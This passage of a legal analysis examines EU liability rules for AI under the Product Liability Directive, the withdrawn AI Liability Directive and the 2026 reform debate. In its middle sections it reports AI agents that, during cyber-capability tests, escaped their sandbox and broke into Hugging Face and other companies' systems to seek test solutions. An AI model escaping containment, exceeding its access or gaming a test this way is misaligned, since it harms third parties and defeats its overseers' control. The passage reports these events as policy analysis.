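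Once a claimant has proved a defect, a court must presume causation under Article 10(3) if the damage is typical of that defect. Liver damage, for example, is typical of an app that recommends overdoses. The presumption is harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, because it is harder to say which injuries are typical of flattery.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a security flaw in a product. The third-party rule applies only if the defect also caused the damage, so a company can still argue that a criminal's deliberate act was the only legally relevant cause.

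A criminal may also use an AI model to attack something else. The victim must then show that the model was defective because it helped with the attack. The provider has a useful argument in Recital 46, which limits reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", because hacking is predictable but not lawful. But the recital explains the presumption for obvious malfunctions, while Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances. If providers routinely train models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, the public can reasonably expect a model to resist such requests to some degree.

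### The development risk defence

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but the company must prove this from the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, and its own ignorance is irrelevant. The relevant time can extend beyond release to the period when the company still controls the product. A provider that still hosts a 2027 model in 2029 would probably have to take account of what researchers had learned in between, although the article joins the two times with "or", which is less clear than "and" would have been.

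Recital 32 is difficult to reconcile with this defence, because it provides that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. Every developer of general-purpose models knows that the models sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, so the defence fails if a court treats this unpredictability as the defect. But if the court treats a particular failure as the defect, such as an obscure string of characters disabling the model's safety training, the developer may be able to show that nobody could have found it.

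The directive does not specify how broadly to describe a defect. A broad description fits recital 32 better, but the broadest possible description would abolish the defence for AI, which the legislators did not do. A provider could also argue that the recital concerns products that keep learning after release, not models with fixed weights.

A developer's published risk evaluations weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered a defect. It can hardly claim this about deception, for example, if it has reported that its model sometimes deceives users. Companies still gain little by not testing or not publishing. The standard is objective, so competitors' published findings count against a company that did no tests, and a court can order a company to disclose results it kept to itself. Secrecy probably helps more at an earlier stage, because people who have never heard of a risk are less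 likely to sue and may lack the facts to make a claim plausible enough for disclosure.

Member states can remove the defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing exceptions to it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also create new exceptions for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could try to create one for general-purpose models, but it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

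### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but found no tampering with public models. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets among the material OpenAI's models reached.

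Hugging Face would have no claim under the PLD even if the new rules had already applied, because it is a company and its costs were for investigating and repairing its business systems. Individual customers would have no claim just because someone had accessed their data, since Article 6 covers data only if it is destroyed or corrupted. Hugging Face would need another basis for a claim, and HSF Kramer expects the familiar principles of duty, breach and causation to apply.

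Suppose instead that the agents had shut down a medical device in someone's home. That person would have a recognised injury, but OpenAI could rely on Article 11(1)(a), which protects a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model, never intended for release, drove most of the activity. A product is placed on the market only if it is supplied to others, so OpenAI would be able to prove that it had not placed this model on the market.

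"Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if the product was not on the market before. The victim could argue that OpenAI develops models for profit and was using this one. The definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make products for their own use, and the European Law Institute traces these provisions to *Veedfald*, the case of the hospital's own fluid. But that hospital was using its fluid to treat a patient, whereas OpenAI was still finding out what its model could do. The amended AI Act also refers to tests before a system is put into service, and a court might well follow that usage. If the test ran on servers outside the EU, the victim would also have to explain how the model was used in the EU.

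The other model that OpenAI names, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on the market already, since OpenAI contrasts it with a "pre-release" model. OpenAI could argue that it never sold a version without the usual safeguards. The PLD therefore offers little protection against accidents during development, when a developer may be running its most capable models with the fewest restrictions. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes harm during testing as part of the renewed debate about liability.

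The incident weakens the development risk defence for later products. After OpenAI's account, a developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have known an agent might break out of a test environment and attack another company.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Suppose that in March 2028 criminals use an AI agent to attack a hospital. The agent, built on a general-purpose model released in 2027, finds a flaw in the patient-record software, copies 200,000 records and locks the system for nine days. Doctors cannot see allergies or test results, and several patients die or suffer lasting injuries. The losses, all invented, are as follows.

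| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the PLD? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries of patients | €12m | Yes, by patients or those who take over their claims |
| The hospital's repairs and cancelled operations | €45m | No |
| Extra costs at neighbouring hospitals | €3m | No |
| Exposure of patients' records | €20m | No, though data protection law may apply |

The patients' best target is probably the maker of the record software. A security flaw can be a defect, and the criminals' involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. Chambers notes that a breach of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, can inform a court's view of whether a product was defective. However, the Act's full requirements cover new products only from 11 December 2027. If the maker had issued a security update that the hospital never installed, it could argue that it had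 met its responsibilities. The patients would reply that the flaw had been there since the software was sold, and that they were not responsible for the hospital's carelessness.

A claim against the model provider is much harder. The patients would first have to find out which model the criminals used. When Hugging Face disclosed its incident, it did not know which model was behind the attack, and it found out because OpenAI came forward, which criminals won't do. Disclosure under Article 9 doesn't solve the problem, because the patients need a defendant and a plausible claim against that defendant to obtain it. The three-year period for suing does not start until the patients know, or should know, whom to sue, but their right to compensation normally expires after ten years regardless.

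If the claimants identify the model, they must show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. That would be easier if the model had complied with a plain request to attack a hospital than if the criminals had spent weeks getting around its safeguards. The provider would argue that the criminals could have used a competitor's model with the same result, and national law would determine whether that defeats the claim.

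### How much of a large-scale harm developers would pay for

In the hospital example, companies would pay at most €12m of the €80m loss, or 15%, and the model provider might pay nothing. If the provider paid nothing, its share *s* in the deterrence formula would be zero. Nobody has measured the share for real AI incidents, and it would vary greatly between them. An engineered pathogen would mainly kill and injure people, so the PLD would cover much more of the harm, though not the revenue that businesses lost in a lockdown. If trading agents set off a financial crash, or a model helped to manipulate an election, the share could be close to zero.

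The PLD doesn't limit how much a developer may owe for the harms it covers. Article 15 bars limits in national law as well as in contracts, and recital 56 rules out financial ceilings. But the directive doesn't require insurance, so in practice a developer's assets may set a limit. Member states are allowed but not required to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

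The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. In its report, it must cover costs and benefits, compare the EU with other OECD countries, and examine whether companies can get product liability insurance. Member states must publish final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, but not settlements. Many of the American lawsuits over social media, chatbots and similar products have ended in settlements, according to the European Law Institute. If European cases go the same way, the Commission may have very few judgments about AI to study in 2030.

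## What was lost with the AI Liability Directive, and the dispute over replacing it

In the hospital example, €68m of the €80m loss falls outside the PLD. The hospital would have to rely on national fault-based law to recover its own €45m from the model provider. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have made that claim easier to prove.

### How the directive would have worked

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have let any victim, including a company or a public body, use its new rules against anyone whose fault contributed to harm from an AI system. The rules would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates, but they did not cover claims for breach of contract or create a new right to compensation. The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024) gives the example of a car insurer's pricing software that discriminates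 against a customer because its developer carelessly trained it on the wrong data. The PLD does not cover this purely financial loss, but if national law let the customer sue the developer, the AILD would have made the claim easier to prove.

The directive would mostly have helped claimants prove causation, which has two steps in an AI case. The defendant's fault must have influenced the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. Article 4 would have required courts to presume the first step if it was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove the second step, and that the defendant had broken a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".

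Suppose the model provider in the hospital example never tested whether its agent would attack medical systems, and a court finds this negligent. The hospital can show that the agent locked its records but will struggle to show that a test would have led to a safeguard that stopped the agent. Under Article 4, the court could have presumed that it would have. The provider would then have had to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the criminals' method defeated every safeguard known at the time.

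The conditions depended on the AI Act's risk categories. A claim against the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. For any other system, the court first had to find that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the causal link.

Article 3 let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Someone still deciding whether to sue could ask for an order against the system's provider or user if the claim was plausible and the company had already refused a request. During a lawsuit, the court could also order disclosure from companies that were not being sued, if the claimant had first tried to get the evidence from the defendant. The PLD does not allow orders before a lawsuit or against companies outside it. If a defendant disobeyed an order under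 Article 3, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

The Commission postponed a decision on strict liability. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation considered it disproportionate. The Commission also argued, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available. Article 5 of the directive would have required the Commission to review the need for strict liability and insurance within five years of the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

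### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no "foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so on 6 October. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that several governments had already questioned the directive's added value at a meeting in November 2024, and that France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to stop it. Some governments asked whether to wait until overlapping laws applied. Parliament was also divided. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge, to propose rejecting it.

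The Commission gave up on the directive early. Talks had stopped until the EU adopted the AI Act and resumed only in July 2024, seven months before the announcement. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. According to Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP responsible for the file, was still preparing a draft report, though even he was willing to drop the directive if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

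Critics suspected American pressure behind the withdrawal. On the day of the announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Financial Times soon afterwards that the aim was to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive. The accusation has persisted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, urging the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. The governments' objections date from before Trump returned to office, so US pressure can't be the whole explanation, though it may have affected the timing.

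In 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had led negotiations on the AI Act, asked the Commission to bring back an updated version of the directive, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive* reports. But in December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

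People who want the AILD back complain that losses the PLD doesn't cover go uncompensated, that victims cannot prove fault, and that the 27 national laws differ. The AILD would have helped much more with some of these problems than with others.

### Losses outside the PLD

In a September 2024 study for Parliament's research service, Philipp Hacker found that the EU needed the AILD alongside the PLD. According to the law firm Noerr's summary, *AI Liability Directive study of the EU Parliament on AI liability*, he thought the PLD did not adequately cover several kinds of loss, including discrimination, violations of personality and intellectual property rights, and purely financial damage. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, replies in *Updated key messages on AILD* that national tort law usually handles these losses already, and that nobody has shown they will be central to future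 AI claims.

The insurers are largely right about national law. German courts, for example, protect people's reputations against text generated by software. In the Autocomplete case of 2013, a businessman sued Google because its search box suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after his name. The Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions were Google's own content, even though software had generated them from other users' searches, and that Google could be liable. But Google generally had to act only once someone had told it about the violation. A person about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record could bring a similar claim. However, if the provider's duty begins only with a complaint, the provider has little reason to prevent the first false statement.

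Purely financial loss is harder to recover in some countries than in others. French law in principle makes anyone whose fault causes a loss pay for it, even if the loss is only financial. German law normally requires something more, such as the breach of a statute intended to protect people like the claimant from that kind of loss. The AILD would not have changed this, so if German law gave a company no claim for the cost of investigating a break-in by an AI agent, the company would still have had none.

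The insurers' doubt about future claims looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has disclosed that one of its models got into real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Most of the direct costs of such incidents fall on businesses, and the PLD does not cover those costs.

### The difficulty of proving fault

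Benifei argues that the withdrawal leaves victims struggling to prove fault and causation, particularly when AI systems make autonomous decisions. This complaint is more serious, but the AILD would have made fault easier to prove only where a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The Commission had rejected fully reversing the burden of proof because it feared this would hamper innovation.

The Belgian government argued in the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) that the system was too complicated for the benefit it offered victims, who would still have to prove the fault, the damage, and the link between the output and the damage. Belgium also pointed out that its own law is more generous in one respect, because breaking a legal rule is normally a fault regardless of whom the rule protects. It thought AI-specific provisions in the PLD would probably have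 been more efficient.

Some national courts already go further than the AILD would have. In a 1968 case about a farmer's chickens that died after being injected with contaminated vaccine, the German Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it had not been at fault. The PLD would not cover the chickens today because they were business property, but this German rule still would. Czechia told the Council that its law has several kinds of liability without fault, such as liability for damage caused by operating a business, and that new rules about fault might distract victims from these better options.

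The clearest loss is disclosure before a lawsuit. Belgium has no such procedure, and Czechia allows it only in competition cases. Denmark reported that its civil law offers victims no help in identifying the liable person, although its courts can sometimes take evidence in advance. Article 3 would have given victims in these countries a new way to seek disclosure, but only if a high-risk system had harmed them.

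### Twenty-seven national laws

The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies to a claim, so a provider with customers throughout the EU may face 27 sets of rules. The Commission estimated that its proposed directive would add €500m to €1.1bn to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, largely by reducing this fragmentation and uncertainty. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an op-ed in The Parliament Magazine, calls the situation without the directive "legal roulette".

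National laws diverge, but the AILD would have harmonised only disclosure and one step in proving causation. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault, list of compensable losses and time limits, and could have adopted rules more favourable to claimants. Insurance Europe therefore expected claimants to keep choosing the most favourable country to sue in, even with the directive.

Differences between national liability rules may also matter less for safety than for legal costs. A provider that offers the same model everywhere in the EU can't easily make it safer in Germany than in Portugal. If one large country's courts impose heavy liability, the precautions the provider takes in response also benefit people in the other countries.

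### What the AILD would have done about general-purpose models

Commission officials thought claimants could use the AILD against the provider of a general-purpose model if the provider's fault had influenced an AI system built on that model. But the Commission drafted the proposal before the AI Act contained rules for such models, and the proposal suited them poorly.

The AILD's right to disclosure would have covered only high-risk systems, so someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot or coding agent could not have used it. A chatbot that helps recruiters choose between applicants is a high-risk system, so a rejected applicant could have obtained evidence from the company that built it. Article 3 would not have let the applicant obtain evidence from the company that developed the underlying model unless that company itself had the duties of a high-risk provider.

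The presumption of causation would have been available for ordinary chatbots and agents, but only after the claimant proved a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage. The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024) describes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm" and leaves open whether breaching one would meet this requirement. If not, the claimant would have needed to find a suitable duty in national law. The same description would help a provider argue in a German court that these duties are not a protective statute.

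Recital 15 also excluded the many cases in which a person considers an AI system's advice and then acts on it. The AILD would probably not have helped the parent in the medication-app example, or the victim of a cyberattack whose attacker had only asked a chatbot for instructions. It might have helped the victim if an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. Belgium objected that many important decisions pass through human review, and quoted Hacker's warning that companies could have people "rubberstamp" the machine's output to escape the rules.

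The AILD would have had a clear advantage over the PLD. It did not require anyone to have placed the AI system on the market, so it could have applied to accidents during testing, and companies such as Hugging Face could have used it. But the presumption would have added little in that case, because OpenAI itself explained how its models had escaped and what they had done. Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that national law compensates its costs. The AILD would also have come too late. Parliament planned to vote in February 2026, and member states would then have had two years to adopt national laws, so the rules could hardly have applied before 2028. The review of strict liability might not have arrived until 2033.

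Hungary, which chaired the Council in late 2024, proposed simplifying Article 4 in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). Its version removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the reference to a duty of care, and the condition that the fault had probably influenced the output. These changes would have made it much easier for a claimant who had proved a model provider's fault to establish causation. However, the governments that had complained about complexity also doubted whether they needed the directive, and simplifying it did not address that doubt.

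### Proposals for a replacement

Hacker's study for Parliament proposed extending the rules to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and to software generally. It recommended replacing the directive with a software liability regulation, which would apply in every EU country without national legislation. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, has also called for a regulation. *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, an Inside Privacy article by lawyers at Covington, reports that Hacker's study left open whether to add strict liability and called for the EU to assess it in more detail. The study also proposed joint liability rules so that companies along the AI supply chain would share responsibility fairly, LexBlog reports.

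These proposals address the AILD's main weaknesses, its focus on high-risk systems and its limited harmonisation. But they are also stronger than the version that some governments were already unwilling to accept. Denmark objected that applying the presumption to all AI, and perhaps all software, would push suppliers of low-risk products to pay for safeguards meant for high-risk ones. This objection is reasonable for a spelling checker but less convincing for a general-purpose model that can break into computer systems. The AI Act may not class such a model as high-risk, because the Act's categories depend mainly on intended use.

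A July 2025 study for the legal affairs committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, concluded that neither the PLD nor the AILD adequately handles the risks of high-risk systems, and called for a separate strict liability regime for them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*. Under that regime, claimants would not have to prove fault, as they mostly would have under the AILD. But the study uses the AI Act's definition of high-risk, so the regime would probably not cover the hacking agents that reopened the debate a year later.

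Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* calls for a duty on providers to anticipate and prevent foreseeable harm from conversations, and for the return of the AILD "at least for chatbots". The duty could make a real difference, but the old AILD would do little for chatbot users unless the Commission also dropped the exclusion for people who act on an AI system's advice.

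### The debate in 2026

Parliament returned to the question in a debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. National fault-based law already applies to testing, so such an act would add most if it removed the need to prove fault or let businesses recover financial losses. Stanciuc does not report that she specified either of these changes.

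Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. According to Jahangir, Virkkunen also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. These statements are about prevention, but Benifei's objection is that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

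Even on prevention, the Act's reach is uncertain. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

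The centre-right is divided on this. In the October debate, Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Defining the rules by what a model can do, instead of how a customer intends to use it, would cover the agents that the high-risk categories miss, and might also cover models before their release.

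The Commission has not changed its position. In the October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council" and pointed to the AI Act and the PLD as laws that already cover some aspects of liability, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). The Commission promised in 2025 to assess whether a new proposal was warranted, according to *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), a 10 November statement by Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal group. By early December 2026, the Commission had not made a new proposal.

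Renew Europe also describes a proposed KIDS Act, which would require providers to protect children from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships and are likely to create emotional dependency. The proposal is meant to prevent harm, but a family might also be able to claim compensation for a breach without any new liability law, because a duty to protect individual children fits the German idea of a protective statute much better than the AI Act's duties on systemic risk do.
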